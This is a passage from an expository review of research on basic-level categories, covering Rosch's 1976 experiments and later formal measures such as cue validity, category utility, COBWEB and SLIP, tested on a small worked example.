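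Participants still listed slightly more attributes for subordinate names than for basic ones, so the basic level is a bend in the curve, not its peak. Rosch and colleagues drew it as an elbow in their graphs. They tested only three levels per taxonomy, so they could locate the bend only roughly. They could not have detected a category between furniture and chair, such as things to sit on.

Seven other students checked the attribute lists and could add or remove an attribute only if all seven agreed. After this check, furniture had no shared attributes, while its basic categories averaged 7.0 and its subordinates 7.8. The six superordinates together had only ten attributes, seven of which described very general functions, such as "you wear it" for clothing. A chair had legs, a seat, a back and arms. "Kitchen chair" added nothing to the list for "chair", while "living-room chair" added that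 it is large and soft and has a cushion.

Students who list attributes from memory may be reporting what they know about a word. To check this, the experimenters paid two people to find 20 examples each of chairs, apples, hammers and six other kinds of thing, and to describe what they saw. These descriptions included every attribute on the checked lists and added only about one per category. To test the movements, the experimenters had a class watch four students sit down on a chair, eat grapes, put on a sock and hammer a nail. The class reported nearly all the movements that others had imagined, and a few more. So the lists do not depend on memory, although they may still depend on knowing the category.

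The third experiment avoided words as far as possible. From a pool of at least 100 pictures for each of 16 categories, the experimenters drew four at random, traced their outlines and adjusted them to the same size and orientation. The categories were four kinds each of clothing, vehicle, animal and furniture. The experimenters then laid one outline over another and computed

overlap ratio = area inside both outlines / area inside only one of them.

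If two outlines each have an area of 100 and share 80, the ratio of shared to unshared area is 80 / (20 + 20) = 2. If they share only 50, it falls to 0.5. In 15 of the 16 categories, members overlapped more with each other than with members of neighbouring categories, so a shirt matched other shirts better than it matched a shoe, a sock or a pair of trousers. The one exception had the smallest difference. Six categories happened to contain two recognisable subordinates, such as sports cars and sedans. Comparing only members of the same subordinate usually raised the overlap again, but in all six categories by less than the step from superordinate to basic level.

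For the fourth experiment, they averaged pairs of outlines by drawing a line midway between them, and asked 40 students to identify the results. When both outlines came from the same basic category, students named it correctly for 25 of 32 drawings on average. They did no better when the two also belonged to the same subordinate category. When the outlines came from different basic categories, such as a chair and a table, students picked the right superordinate from eight options for 11 of 32 drawings, well above the four expected by chance. But some of these drawings still looked like one of the two originals. When students recognised neither, their choices were no better than chance, which suggests that no shape looks like furniture in general.

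### Detecting, matching and verifying

If members of a basic category look alike, its name should help people know what to look for. The next three experiments tested this with the same 18 colour photographs from the six non-biological taxonomies. The second of the three also used a set of line drawings. In the fifth experiment, each card showed a photograph on one side and an abstract pattern in similar colours on the other. Students saw the card for a fifth of a second through a mask of coloured shapes and had to say which side the object was on. One second earlier, they had heard the object's superordinate, basic or subordinate name, or only a warning signal. There were 20 students in each of the four groups.

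The sixth experiment used the priming method that Rosch had applied to "red" and "furniture" the year before. Students judged whether two pictures were physically identical. They heard a category name before half of the pairs and the word "blank" before the other half. In the seventh experiment, 45 students heard a name, saw a picture half a second later, and pressed one of two keys to indicate whether the name was correct.

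| Task | No name | Superordinate name | Basic name | Subordinate name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the object, correct answers | 81% | 69% | 90% | 88% |
| Matching identical photographs after the name | – | 620 ms | 554 ms | 568 ms |
| The same group after "blank" | – | 592 ms | 601 ms | 612 ms |
| Accepting a correct name | – | 591 ms | 535 ms | 659 ms |
| Rejecting a false name | – | 630 ms | 578 ms | 642 ms |

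In the detection task, basic and subordinate names helped equally. The superordinate name did not help. The group that heard it scored 12 points below the group that heard no name, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experimenters had set the difficulty so that people who heard no name would score about 70%, but that group scored 81%, which gives an idea of how much such groups can vary.

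In the matching task, basic names such as "chair" sped up responses by 47 milliseconds for photographs and 54 for line drawings. They worked as "red" had in 1975, not as "furniture" had. Rosch and colleagues took this as a sign that a basic name can call up an image that fits the whole category. People who said they could picture furniture in general were thinking of a particular item, such as a chair, or of a symbol, such as three blue triangles.

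In the earlier tasks, subordinate names had done about as well as basic ones. In the verification task, however, students accepted a basic name 124 milliseconds faster than a subordinate one, and 56 milliseconds faster than a superordinate one. The Berkeley group concluded that people first recognise an object at the basic level, for example as a chair. They speculated that people then infer that it is furniture, and look for further details to see that it is a kitchen chair.

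That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Every false name came from a different superordinate category than the picture. A student who heard "chair" might see a chair or a piece of fruit, but never a table, and so could answer "true" without looking closely enough to tell chairs from other furniture. The choice of false items can change the result. In *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, a slight advantage for "dog" over "animal" emerged only when none of the other pictures showed an animal. The subordinate names were also at a disadvantage, since many were long phrases like "tractor-trailer truck" and the picture followed half a second after the name. Finally, the time people need to check a name they have just heard is indirect evidence about what they see when nobody has suggested a name. In 1978 Rosch wrote only that objects "may be" first recognised at the basic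 level.

### What children put together

Psychologists had long believed that young children do not sort things by kind. When asked to put together what goes together, children tend to make up stories or chains of associations. Rosch and colleagues noticed that the usual tests could be solved only by grouping things at the superordinate level, for instance by putting a dog with a cow. Hardly anyone had asked children to put a dog with another dog, perhaps because this doesn't seem like classification to adults.

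In the eighth experiment, children saw three pictures and pointed to the two that were "the same kind of thing". Some children were shown pairs from the same basic-level category, such as two cats with a car, while others had to match pairs that shared only a superordinate category, such as a cat and a dog, which are both animals. Three-year-olds chose correctly 99% of the time with the basic pairs and 55% with the superordinate ones; guessing would have given 33%. By the age of four the gap had nearly closed, with scores of 100% and 96%.

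In the ninth experiment, older children sorted 16 pictures into groups. Some received a basic-level set of four shoes, four chairs, four cars and four men's faces, while others received a superordinate set of four different items of clothing, four of furniture and so on. Seven of the eight kindergarten children with basic-level sets sorted them by kind, compared with four of the eight with superordinate sets, and the first-graders' results were the same. All the third- and fifth-graders succeeded with either type. Rosch and colleagues reported the difference among the younger children as significant, but their chi-squared value of 3.64 is just short of the usual two-sided threshold of 3.84. The previous experiment, with three-year-olds, is therefore better evidence.

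The children's naming scores count against the idea that they simply put together things that have the same name. Three-year-olds who sorted the basic pairs almost perfectly gave the right name only 65% of the time. Four-year-olds sorted animals and vehicles equally well at the superordinate level but were much better at naming the animals. However, children often understand words that they do not yet say.

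The pictures that did not belong were again the weak point, because two cats were always shown with a vehicle and no child ever had to tell a cat from a dog. The experiments show that small children notice how alike two cats are and find it harder to see what a cat and a dog have in common. They do not establish that a three-year-old's category of cats includes only cats. The experiments also had no subordinate sets, so they did not test whether children sort chairs before they sort kitchen chairs.

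### Names in speech and in sign

The tenth experiment supplied the counts that Brown lacked in 1958. Students went through a packet of colour pictures and wrote down the name of each object. There were three versions of the packet. In the first, every picture came from a different superordinate category, so "furniture" would have been enough to pick out the chair. The second had one picture from each basic category. The third had all 54 pictures, two from each basic category, so students would have needed subordinate names to tell the two chairs apart.

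| Pictures in the packet | Superordinate answers | Basic answers | Subordinate answers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per superordinate category | 0 | 532 | 5 | 2 |
| One per basic category | 0 | 533 | 4 | 2 |
| All 54 | 1 | 530 | 5 | 4 |

Of 1,618 answers, 1,595 were basic-level names. The students had other names to choose from. Others from the same population made no mistakes when they judged whether superordinate names were correct, and for most of the artefacts and fruit they also matched every subordinate name to the right picture. Word frequency does not explain the choice either, because students still favoured basic-level names even though the superordinate word was more common in print in nine of 15 comparisons.

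The packets made almost no difference, which is surprising if people choose names to tell things apart. But nobody was going to read a student's answer of "chair" and then have to pick the right one of two chairs. The experiment shows which name people give when they have no particular purpose, but not how easily a purpose would change it.

For the eleventh experiment, two readers went through Roger Brown's transcripts of a girl called Sarah, whom he had recorded for two hours a week while she was learning to talk. They counted every name she used from the nine taxonomies, leaving out repetitions. In the earliest stage, essentially all of them were basic-level names. She talked about clothing 91 times, for example, using 18 different basic-level words. When 30 three-year-olds named pictures, all but one of their 270 answers were at the basic level. Even their mistakes were basic-level names,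 as when children called grapes blueberries.

The transcripts cover only one child, Sarah, who learned her words from adults. If her parents said "shoe" and hardly ever "clothing", her speech reflects their preference as much as her own. Rosch and colleagues replied that such a habit among adults would itself support their theory. That is a fair answer about language, but the transcripts still can't show that children would arrive at the basic level without help. The three-year-olds' sorting is more direct evidence on that question.

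The last experiment tested which names a language can do without. American Sign Language seemed to have fewer fixed signs for objects than English has words, though deaf and hearing Americans live among the same objects. Boyes-Braem, who was fluent in the language, interviewed three deaf native signers and a hearing linguist about all 90 names. She counted a category as having a sign if any of them knew a consistent sign or combination of signs for it. In the non-biological taxonomies, signs existed for 90% of the basic categories, 33% of the superordinate categories and 8% of the subordinate categories.

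Four informants are few, but under this rule their answers could err only by counting too many signs. Rosch also reports that Newport and Bellugi found the same pattern in 1978, with basic categories the most likely to have single signs. Signers could form some superordinates by listing a few typical members.

### Tree, fish and bird

In the biological taxonomies, the steep rise in shared attributes came at tree, fish and bird, one level higher than the Berkeley group had expected. Berlin's work on folk classification had led them to expect it at oak, trout and sparrow. After the seven students had checked the lists, birds in general had 14 attributes, including feathers, wings, a beak, laying eggs and flying. The list for sparrows added only that the bird is small and brown.

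| Taxonomy | Attributes at the top level | At the level of oak, trout and sparrow | At the level of white oak and song sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 10 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Fish | 8 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Bird | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

The movement experiment gave the same result. Students agreed on eight movements for trees in general and on an average of 6.0 for maple, birch and oak. When other students matched names to pictures, they confused oaks with maples and made mistakes with all the fish, but got the birds right. Sign language had signs for all three general categories and for 22% of those at the level Berlin considered fundamental. Rosch and colleagues accepted that "tree", "fish" and "bird" were the basic categories for their participants. In the attribute and movement experiments, the evidence for this is the small gain from these categories to more specific ones. Rosch and colleagues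 had not collected lists for "plant" or "animal", so they could not measure the gain from those broader categories to the basic ones.

They considered two explanations. One was that the anthropologists were wrong and the genus is not a natural level. A field guide to North American trees offers some support for this. Anyone picturing a typical oak and a typical maple will expect them to differ in the shape of the tree, the leaf and the seed, but across all the varieties of each genus, oaks and maples overlap in all three.

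Berlin answered that people who make a folk classification live in one place and meet only a few of the varieties in each genus. The oaks and maples around one village may differ clearly even if the two genera overlap across a continent. English also has many single words for kinds of tree, fish and bird, and far fewer for kinds of chair, shirt or hammer, which suggests that English speakers once treated oak and trout as basic. The Berkeley group preferred this second explanation, that biological taxonomies have two possible basic levels and students from the city did not know enough about nature to use the lower one.

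Evidence from old books fits the idea that people have lost this knowledge. Wolff, Medin and Pankratz (1999), in *Evolution and devolution of folkbiological knowledge*, studied written material from the sixteenth to the twentieth century in the *Oxford English Dictionary*. The use of words for trees fell steeply only after the nineteenth century. Writers may also have changed their subjects, so fewer mentions of elms do not prove that fewer people could recognise one. Still, the timing is consistent with the idea that town life made English speakers lose their knowledge of trees.

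The loss matters for more than the three biological taxonomies, because the adults in these experiments were students, mostly from psychology courses. *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge* argues that American college students have so little experience of nature that results from them do not generalise to humanity. This is less of a concern for chairs and hammers, which students use every day.

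But ignorance may not be the whole explanation. In *Conceptual organization*, Medin and Waxman note that Berlin and Rosch studied different plants and animals and used different measures. Berlin relied largely on naming, while many of Rosch's tasks involved perception. Medin and other researchers therefore tried a task that neither had used. They told students that downy woodpeckers have a certain enzyme and asked how likely it was that all woodpeckers, all birds or all animals have it too. If "bird" were the students' privileged level, their confidence should have stayed high for all birds and dropped for all animals. Instead, it dropped between woodpeckers and birds, as Berlin's theory predicts. Itzaj Maya in Guatemala, who know their forest very well, gave nearly identical results.

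The same kind of student thus seems to have one privileged level for describing living things and a lower one for reasoning about them. A student who could not pick out a woodpecker may still assume that woodpeckers are a distinct kind and that members of a kind are alike inside. That assumption is enough for guessing about an enzyme, but listing attributes requires knowing what the birds are like. Different measures therefore need not agree on a single basic level, even for one group of people. The measures in the 1976 experiments did agree, but none of them tested this kind of reasoning.

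### Structure for a knower

The mismatch over trees raised the question of why the basic level should depend on who is looking if it reflects bundles of attributes in the world. Rosch and colleagues answered that their claim had always included a knower. For a creature that can perceive feathers, fur and wings, it is a fact that wings go with feathers more often than with fur. A dog can smell differences that people cannot, and it interacts with objects differently, so it will find different bundles. The world as a bat, a frog or a bee perceives it must differ from ours even more.

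People can overlook attributes or fail to notice which ones go together. They can also exaggerate, treating what is true of most members of a category as true of all. For example, the students listed "flies" as an attribute of birds, even though penguins don't fly. Rosch and colleagues gave the same explanation as they had for "vehicle" in 1975, that people think of typical members. This connected the basic level to the earlier work on prototypes. In their view, people can distort the correlations in the world in these ways, but they cannot create correlations where none exist.

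The responses of one participant, a former aircraft mechanic, suggested how knowledge can affect categorisation. For most students, "airplane" was a basic category with a short list of attributes. The mechanic could list many more, and his movements differed according to the engine he was working on. He pictured an aeroplane's underside and engines, while others imagined it from the side or top. He could still take an ordinary person's perspective and list what all aeroplanes have in common. His distinctions also had limits, as he thought that single-engine and twin-engine Cessnas were very similar and would probably count as subordinate categories.

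An anecdote about one man cannot settle how expertise changes categories, and Rosch and colleagues asked for systematic studies, a suggestion that Tanaka and Taylor (1991) later recalled. But Rosch's group expected that, however much a person knows, there is a level below which a new distinction always adds fewer attributes than the new categories share. The only way around this limit is to consider a smaller world. If nothing existed except very short Phillips screwdrivers, then inch-long screwdrivers could form a basic category. The group thought this might describe the classification system of a specialised machine, but not the mind of a human expert.

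Two years later Rosch was less sure that attributes, the starting point of the experiments, were inherent in the real world, and she wrote of the "perceived world" instead. One reason was that the students had listed many functions. "You eat on it" is true of a table only in relation to people and their meals. People may also treat a wing as a separate part of a bird partly because they already have the category "bird". Rosch expected a category system that drifted too far from the world to move back towards it in time. But if existing categories help shape the attributes, researchers cannot simply measure attributes first and derive categories from them. She looked for a more basic unit in everyday events such as meals, in which objects like tables and chairs serve as props.

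## 1982 to 2001: the search for a formula that picks out the basic level

If the basic level reflects how attributes cluster, it should be possible to calculate which level is basic. Given a list of every object's attributes, one could compute a score for "furniture", "chair" and "kitchen chair", and the name people prefer should score highest. Psychologists and computer scientists proposed several such scores between 1976 and 2001.

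An invented world of eight objects is enough to compare the formulas. Four are furniture (two chairs and two lamps) and four are clothing (two shirts and two shoes). Each object is also the only member of a subordinate category, such as kitchen chair. Furniture and clothing each have one feature that all their members share and nothing else has. Each of the four basic categories has four such features, and each object has one of its own. The kitchen chair therefore has six features: one it shares with all the furniture, four it shares with only the other chair, and one it shares with nothing. Real categories overlap more, but this example keeps the arithmetic simple.

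### Total cue validity

Rosch and colleagues proposed that the basic level is the one with the highest total cue validity. The cue validity of a feature f for a category c is P(c|f), the probability that something with feature f belongs to c. A category's total is the sum of the cue validities of its features. In the small world, anything with a chair's seat is a chair, so the cue validity of the seat is 1 for "chair". It is only 0.5 for "kitchen chair", because the other chair has a seat too.

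Gregory Murphy objected in 1982 that a category's total cue validity can never be lower than that of a narrower category within it. Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, restate the argument using wings as an example. A thing with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird, since every bird is an animal. The same holds for any feature, so cue validity never falls as one moves up a taxonomy. A broader category also includes the features of more members. If one counts every feature that any member has, the totals are 13 for furniture, 6.5 for chair and 3.25 for kitchen chair. If people chose names by total cue validity, they would always prefer the most general one available.

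Rosch and colleagues had anticipated the problem in a footnote, where they wrote that the total is not a probability and should reflect attributes common to the category. Furniture then scores only 1, for the single feature that all furniture has. A chair scores 4 for its own features and 0.5 for the furniture feature, which makes 4.5. A kitchen chair scores 1 for its own feature, 2 for the four features it shares with the other chair and 0.25 for the furniture feature, which makes 3.25, so the basic level, chair, now scores highest.

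So Murphy's objection defeats the simple sum, but not the version Rosch intended. That version, however, is vague. Rosch and colleagues spoke of attributes common to "all or most" members without saying how many are enough, which matters for features like flying that most birds have and penguins lack. The restriction to common attributes also brings in a second quantity, P(f|c), the probability that a member of the category has the feature, which psychologists call category validity.

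Category validity alone cannot pick out the basic level either, because it errs in the opposite direction, towards the most specific categories. Douglas Medin noted in 1983 that a robin is more likely to fly than a bird is. In the small world, the average category validity of the features found in a category is 0.46 for furniture, 0.86 for chair and 1 for kitchen chair. The basic level might therefore be a compromise between the two probabilities.

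### Jones's product

In 1983 Gregory Jones suggested multiplying them:

K(c, f) = P(f|c) · P(c|f).

For the seat, this gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for furniture, 1 × 1 = 1 for chair and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for kitchen chair. Jones then assigned each feature to the category with the highest product and counted the features in each category. The seat goes to chair, as do the other three chair features. The scores are 1 for furniture, 4 for chair and 1 for kitchen chair.

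Corter and Gluck asked why one should multiply the probabilities rather than combine them some other way, and why a feature should count towards only one category. The one-category rule makes a large difference. Without it, the products add up to 6 for furniture, 5.5 for chair and 3.25 for kitchen chair, so the superordinate scores highest.

### Guessing an object's features

In 1985, Mark Gluck and James Corter had instead started by asking what a category is good for. They answered that it helps people predict the features of things and tell each other about them. They called their measure of this benefit category utility.

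Suppose that someone has to guess whether an unseen object has feature f. Experiments on guessing had found that people tend to match probabilities: if 60% of objects have the feature, they guess "yes" about 60% of the time. The probability that the object has the feature and that the person says so is then P(f) × P(f), or P(f)². If the person learns that the object belongs to category c, it becomes P(f|c)². The gain is the difference between the two, and it arises only as often as members of c turn up. Adding up the gains over all features gives

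CU(c) = P(c) · [Σ P(f|c)² − Σ P(f)²].

Corter and Gluck use tabloid newspapers as an example. If a third of newspapers are tabloids, and 90% of tabloids have a picture on the cover compared with 60% of all newspapers, then the cover picture adds 0.33 × (0.81 − 0.36), or about 0.15, to the tabloid category's score. Black ink adds nothing because every newspaper has it.

In the small world, Σ P(f)² is 1.625. The calculation for each level is:

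| Category | P(c) | Σ P(f given c)² | Gain in correct guesses | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.5 | 3.25 | 1.625 | 0.81 |
| Chair | 0.25 | 5.5 | 3.875 | 0.97 |
| Kitchen chair | 0.125 | 6 | 4.375 | 0.55 |

Learning that something is a kitchen chair improves the guesses most, but the measure still ranks "chair" first because kitchen chairs are rarer than chairs in general. The first part of the formula, P(c) · P(f|c)², equals Jones's product, K(c, f), multiplied by P(f), so category utility gives common features more weight than rare ones.

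Corter and Gluck tested the measure on the checked attribute lists from 1976 for fruit, furniture and musical instruments. All nine basic categories scored higher than both their superordinate and their subordinates. The higher score relative to the superordinate was guaranteed, because each calculation included only members of that superordinate. Learning that something is a fruit adds no information when everything is a fruit, so every superordinate scored exactly 0.

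To give the superordinates a chance of being picked, Corter and Gluck added an imaginary rival category of the same size with entirely different features. Category utility then identified five of the nine basic categories (all three kinds of furniture, guitar and piano). But "fruit" now scored higher than "apple", "peach" and "grapes", a result that depended on assuming that nothing in the rival category was sweet or edible. When Corter and Gluck let the rival share two of the features of fruit, "apple" and "peach" again scored higher than "fruit". Whether "apple" is basic therefore depends on what else is in the world, which is reasonable, but the 1976 lists covered too little of the world to settle the question.

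Artificial categories avoid this problem because the experimenter determines everything in them. In an experiment published in 1982, Murphy and Edward Smith taught people names for 16 drawings of made-up tools at three levels. People took 678 milliseconds to verify a middle-level name, 723 for a specific one and 879 for a general one. Category utility was also highest at the middle level, at 0.47. But it was almost the same for specific names (0.30) and general names (0.31), even though people took 156 milliseconds longer to verify the general names than the specific ones.

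In 1983, Joachim Hoffmann and C. Ziessler arranged drawings into three hierarchies so that the easiest level was the top one, the middle one or the bottom one. Category utility was highest at the easiest level in two of the hierarchies, and in the other it was tied between that level and another. These experiments show that the distribution of features is enough to make one level easier than the others. The names were all new to the participants, so neither word frequency nor childhood learning can explain the result.

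### COBWEB

Category utility can also serve to build categories. Fisher (1987), in *Knowledge Acquisition Via Incremental Conceptual Clustering*, described a program called COBWEB that sorts objects into a tree without being told what the categories are. It takes the objects one at a time. At each level of the tree it can place the new object in an existing category, create a new category for it, merge two categories or split one. It chooses the option that gives the highest average category utility across the n categories at that level:

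CU(C₁, …, Cₙ) = (1/n) · Σₖ P(Cₖ) · [Σ P(f|Cₖ)² − Σ P(f)²].

Fisher illustrates this with short descriptions of animals that list their body covering, heart chambers, body temperature and type of fertilisation. After a fish and an amphibian, the program receives a mammal and creates a new category for it. It then puts a bird in the same category as the mammal, since both have four heart chambers and a regulated temperature. When it receives a second fish, it merges the fish and amphibian categories. In the small furniture and clothing example, the same formula gives a higher score to a first division into the four basic categories than to one into the two superordinates.

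Fisher also gave COBWEB the votes of United States senators on 14 issues in 1985, without their party affiliations. It divided the senators into two groups that corresponded roughly to conservatives and liberals. No vote was common to every member of either group, though 88% of the conservative group had supported aid to the Nicaraguan Contras. Rosch and Mervis had found the same structure in furniture and vehicles, and COBWEB produced it even though it was designed only to make features predictable.

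One test measured how useful COBWEB's categories were for inferring attributes of diseased soybean plants, using 47 cases that each had 35 attributes and one of four diagnoses. After training on five cases, COBWEB inferred the diagnosis of the others correctly 88% of the time, and after ten it made no mistakes. Diagnosis was easy to infer because it depended strongly on the other attributes. Averaged over all attributes, COBWEB was right 87% of the time after training on half the cases, compared with 74% for always guessing the most common value. For four attributes that had little connection with the rest, using the categories made the guesses worse.

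These results support Gluck and Corter's claim that categories with high utility help with prediction, but they do not show that people form categories the way COBWEB does. COBWEB's tree depends partly on the order in which objects arrive, and the program needed three passes through the soybean cases to recover the four diseases. It also sorts every object from the top of the tree down, whereas people seem to start in the middle.

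Fisher (1988), in *A Computational Account of Basic Level and Typicality Effects*, dealt with this last difference by adding shortcuts from each feature to the category for which Jones's product was highest. The program recognised an object at the category with the most support, and it started at the right level for all three of Hoffmann and Ziessler's hierarchies. Fisher then tried the letter strings from Rosch and Mervis (1975). The typical string HMQBL gave its category a support of 4, while the atypical QBLFS gave it 2, because some of its letters pointed to narrower categories. Fisher assumed that recognition time is one divided by support, so the program needed 0.25 units of time for HMQBL and 0.5 for QBLFS.

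One mechanism produced both a basic level and a typicality effect, which earlier models had treated separately. The result depended partly on the assumption about time, however. Fisher also derived a prediction that nobody had tested. A senator who is typical of a small group of southern Democrats but atypical of conservatives should be recognised slowly, even as a member of the small group.

### Counting the tests

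Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns thought the earlier measures left out the number of things a person has to check. In *Debunking the Basic Level* (1997), they first compared those measures with their own on eight experiments that had timed people at three levels. They gave a measure one point for each level it ranked correctly by speed. Category utility scored 12 out of 24, while Jones's measure and their own each scored 20.

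Gosselin and Schyns concluded that category utility is strongly biased against specific categories. The small world shows how such a bias can arise. The kitchen chair has the largest gain in correct guesses and misses the highest score only because the formula multiplies that gain by 0.125. They calculated that each specific category would have needed at least 29 extra features for the formula to match people who knew a great deal about dogs or birds.

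Gosselin and Schyns developed their own measure into a model called SLIP (Strategy Length and Internal Practicability), which they published in full in 2001. Their 2000 paper, *The Determinants of Basic-Level Performance*, explains strategy length with a car park that contains a pink Porsche, a lime-green Porsche and a pink Toyota. To find the pink Porsche, one has to check both colour and shape, so the strategy length is 2. Practicability is how easily one can carry out each check. It is higher when any of several features would identify the object, because a person is more likely to hit on one of them.

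The model imagines someone who uses the shortest possible strategy but whose attention sometimes slips to a random feature. Let S be the probability of a slip, which Gosselin and Schyns set at 0.5. R is the share of the object's features that would settle the check. C is one divided by the number of places where those features might appear. The probability of completing a check on any one attempt is

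ψ = C(1 − S) + C · S · R.

A strategy of n equally easy checks takes n/ψ attempts on average. In the small world every category has a feature of its own, so n is 1, and C is 1 if each feature has a fixed place. Four of the kitchen chair's six features show that it is a chair, so ψ = 0.5 + 0.5 × 4/6 = 0.83 and the decision takes 1.20 attempts on average. Only one feature shows that it is furniture, and one that it is a kitchen chair, so each of those decisions takes an average of 1.71 attempts. SLIP therefore also predicts an advantage for "chair".

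Gosselin and Schyns tested the two factors separately by having students learn general and specific categories of computer-generated objects, each a chain of simple solid shapes. When one shape identified the general category but the specific one required two, students verified the general name in 896 milliseconds and the specific name in 1,256. When the specific category required one shape and the general one required two, they verified the specific name in 948 milliseconds and the general name in 1,240. The number of interchangeable shapes had a smaller effect. Students verified names in 700 milliseconds when any of three shapes could confirm them, and in 781 when only one could.

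A third experiment combined the factors in three more conditions. SLIP predicted the right pattern in all seven conditions of the three experiments, including one where the two levels should be equally fast. Gosselin and Schyns reported that Jones's measure predicted five correctly and category utility four, but their printed scores for Jones's measure fit only four.

The test suited SLIP in some ways. Gosselin and Schyns designed the objects to vary exactly the two factors in their model. Students had to memorise the defining shapes of every category, and before each object appeared they picked out the right definition from a list. People who recognise a chair in a kitchen have never learned such a definition. The experiments show that the number of checks matters when people know what to check, but with everyday categories they may not know.

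Gosselin and Schyns reported that SLIP predicted the results of 22 older experiments better than its rivals did. But they also noted that people in those experiments were usually fastest at the middle level and slowest at the most specific one. A model that always predicted this order would be right 58% of the time without using any features, so SLIP's record should be compared with that baseline. In the doctoral thesis *Why Do We SLIP to the Basic Level* (2000), Gosselin added more rival models, including one based on data compression, and tested naming as well as verification.

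### Informative and distinctive

Murphy, who had objected to cue validity, favoured an explanation that did not need an exact formula. *Parts in object concepts* (Murphy, 1991) describes basic categories as highly differentiated, meaning that they are both informative and distinctive. "Car" is informative because it conveys a thing's shape, parts, materials and use, while "vehicle" conveys much less. "Two-door sedan" conveys slightly more than "car", but two-door sedans are easy to confuse with four-door ones.

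The formulas express this same trade-off in numbers. The verbal version is easier to defend because it doesn't specify how much distinctiveness is worth a given amount of information, but that also makes it harder to test when two levels are close. Still, it explains why the most specific name can be slow to verify even though it fits the object best.

Neither the formulas nor the idea of differentiation distinguishes between kinds of feature. Tversky and Hemenway noticed that parts, such as a handle or a seat, are especially common at the basic level. They separated parts from other attributes, such as being red or heavy, in the 1976 attribute lists. In the checked lists, parts made up 20% of the attributes of superordinate categories like furniture, 64% at the basic level and 60% at the subordinate level.

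They also collected lists for "plant" and "animal", which the 1976 study had lacked, and compared them with lists for a middle level (tree, flower, fish and bird) and for more specific kinds. In the unchecked lists, parts made up 25% of what people listed for plants and animals, 70% at the middle level and 46% for the specific kinds. At the middle level, 71% of the parts came in the first half of a person's list. These results support the 1976 conclusion that "tree", "fish" and "bird" are basic for American students.

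Parts also distinguish basic categories from their neighbours. Among 20 kinds of vehicle, a typical part belonged to three, and a typical attribute that was not a part belonged to six. Cars and buses may both be heavy and carry passengers, but many of their parts differ. Different kinds of chair, by contrast, mostly have the same parts.

Tversky and Hemenway argued that parts explain why so many of the 1976 experiments agreed. An object's parts largely determine its outline, and people direct their movements at parts, as when they grasp a handle or sit on a seat. Many parts also connect how an object looks with what it is for, as a blade's thin, sharp edge lets it cut. If names follow the divisions that people see and use, naming should favour the same level.

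However, this evidence comes from what people list, so it shows that parts and the basic level are correlated but not that one causes the other. Murphy separated the two in five experiments. In some, he used brightly coloured rectangular patterns that had hardly any parts. Categories at the middle level differed in size, colour, border and texture, and people still identified the patterns fastest at that level. In others, he added colours and textures to objects that did have parts, which could strengthen the middle level's advantage or remove it. Murphy concluded that parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a basic level. Most objects are unlike flat coloured patterns, though, and parts may still be the main way categories differ outside the laboratory.

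### Which features count

Every measure in this debate needs a list of features, and there is no neutral way to write one. In the small world, suppose someone records a chair's legs, seat, back and arms as a single feature, "shaped like a chair", and does the same for the other basic categories. The results change even though the objects are the same. The three numbers in each cell are for furniture, chair and kitchen chair.

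| Measure | Four features per basic category | One feature per basic category |
|---|---|---|
| Total cue validity, common features only | 1 / 4.5 / 3.25 | 1 / 1.5 / 1.75 |
| Jones's measure | 1 / 4 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Category utility | 0.81 / 0.97 / 0.55 | 0.44 / 0.41 / 0.27 |
| SLIP (fewer attempts are better) | 1.71 / 1.20 / 1.71 | 1.50 / 1.50 / 1.50 |

With the shorter list, none of the measures picks out the chair. Total cue validity is highest for the kitchen chair, category utility is highest for furniture, and the other two measures are tied.

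The problem also affects real data. Tversky and Hemenway found that people leave out attributes they know to be true. They mention a trunk for "tree" but not for "pine tree", presumably because they are contrasting pines with other trees, all of which have trunks. The unchecked lists therefore show fewer parts for specific categories than for basic ones, while the checked lists restore many of the missing parts, so a formula's input depends on which kind of list is used.

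People may not see the features that an experimenter designed into the objects. Murphy built his coloured patterns with one feature at the top level, three more at the middle level and one more at the bottom. According to Gosselin and Schyns, people who described the patterns listed an average of 1 feature at the top, 5.75 more in the middle and 0.87 more at the bottom.

Researchers can also apply the same measure in different ways. For Murphy and Smith's made-up tools, Corter and Gluck reported that Jones's measure wrongly gave the highest score to the most general level, while Gosselin and Schyns found that the middle level scored highest. The main difference appears to be which categories they compared when assigning a feature to one of them. Corter and Gluck compared only categories along one branch, such as fruit, apple and Delicious apple. Peach is not on that branch, so a peach's fuzz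 counts towards fruit. Gosselin and Schyns compared all the categories. In the small world, Corter and Gluck's method gives 7 for furniture, 5 for chair and 1 for kitchen chair, instead of 1, 4 and 1.

Corter and Gluck acknowledged some of these limits. Their measure treats all features as equally noticeable, though one could add weights, and it ignores correlations between features, which people are sensitive to. Murphy and Medin had argued in 1985 that a category also depends on people's theories about why its features belong together. Corter and Gluck replied that people can learn which features go with a category even when they see no reason for it, as they do in experiments with made-up objects. They also reported a reviewer's suggestion that theories may determine which features people consider, and that a measure of similarity could then be applied to those features.

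That division of labour answers only part of the objection. A formula can make a real prediction if researchers fix the list of features before they look at which level people prefer, and they can do this with artificial categories. For everyday categories such as chairs and apples, the list comes from people who already have the categories, so the difficulty that Rosch raised in 1978 remains.

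## 1978 to the 2000s: are prototypes stored, or only an effect?

Measures such as category utility score a category from its features and don't specify what people remember about it. Rosch also left that question open in 1978, declining to infer stored prototypes from prototype effects. Psychologists proposed three main answers. One was that people average the chairs they have seen into a summary and compare new objects with it. Another was that people remember many individual chairs, called exemplars, and compare new objects with those. In 1985, Murphy and Medin proposed that people also rely on knowing why a category's features belong together, for example that a chair has a seat at about knee height so that someone can sit on it.

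Until 1978 the evidence seemed to favour the idea that people store a prototype, an average of the examples they have seen. In experiments that Michael Posner and Steven Keele began in 1968, people learned to sort distorted versions of a pattern of dots. They then classified the undistorted pattern, the prototype, about as well as the patterns they had practised on, even though they had never seen it. After several days, their performance had declined more on the old patterns than on the prototype. It looked as if they had stored an average that outlasted their memories of individual patterns. In *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978), Medin and Schaffer showed that both results could arise without a stored average.

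### The two models

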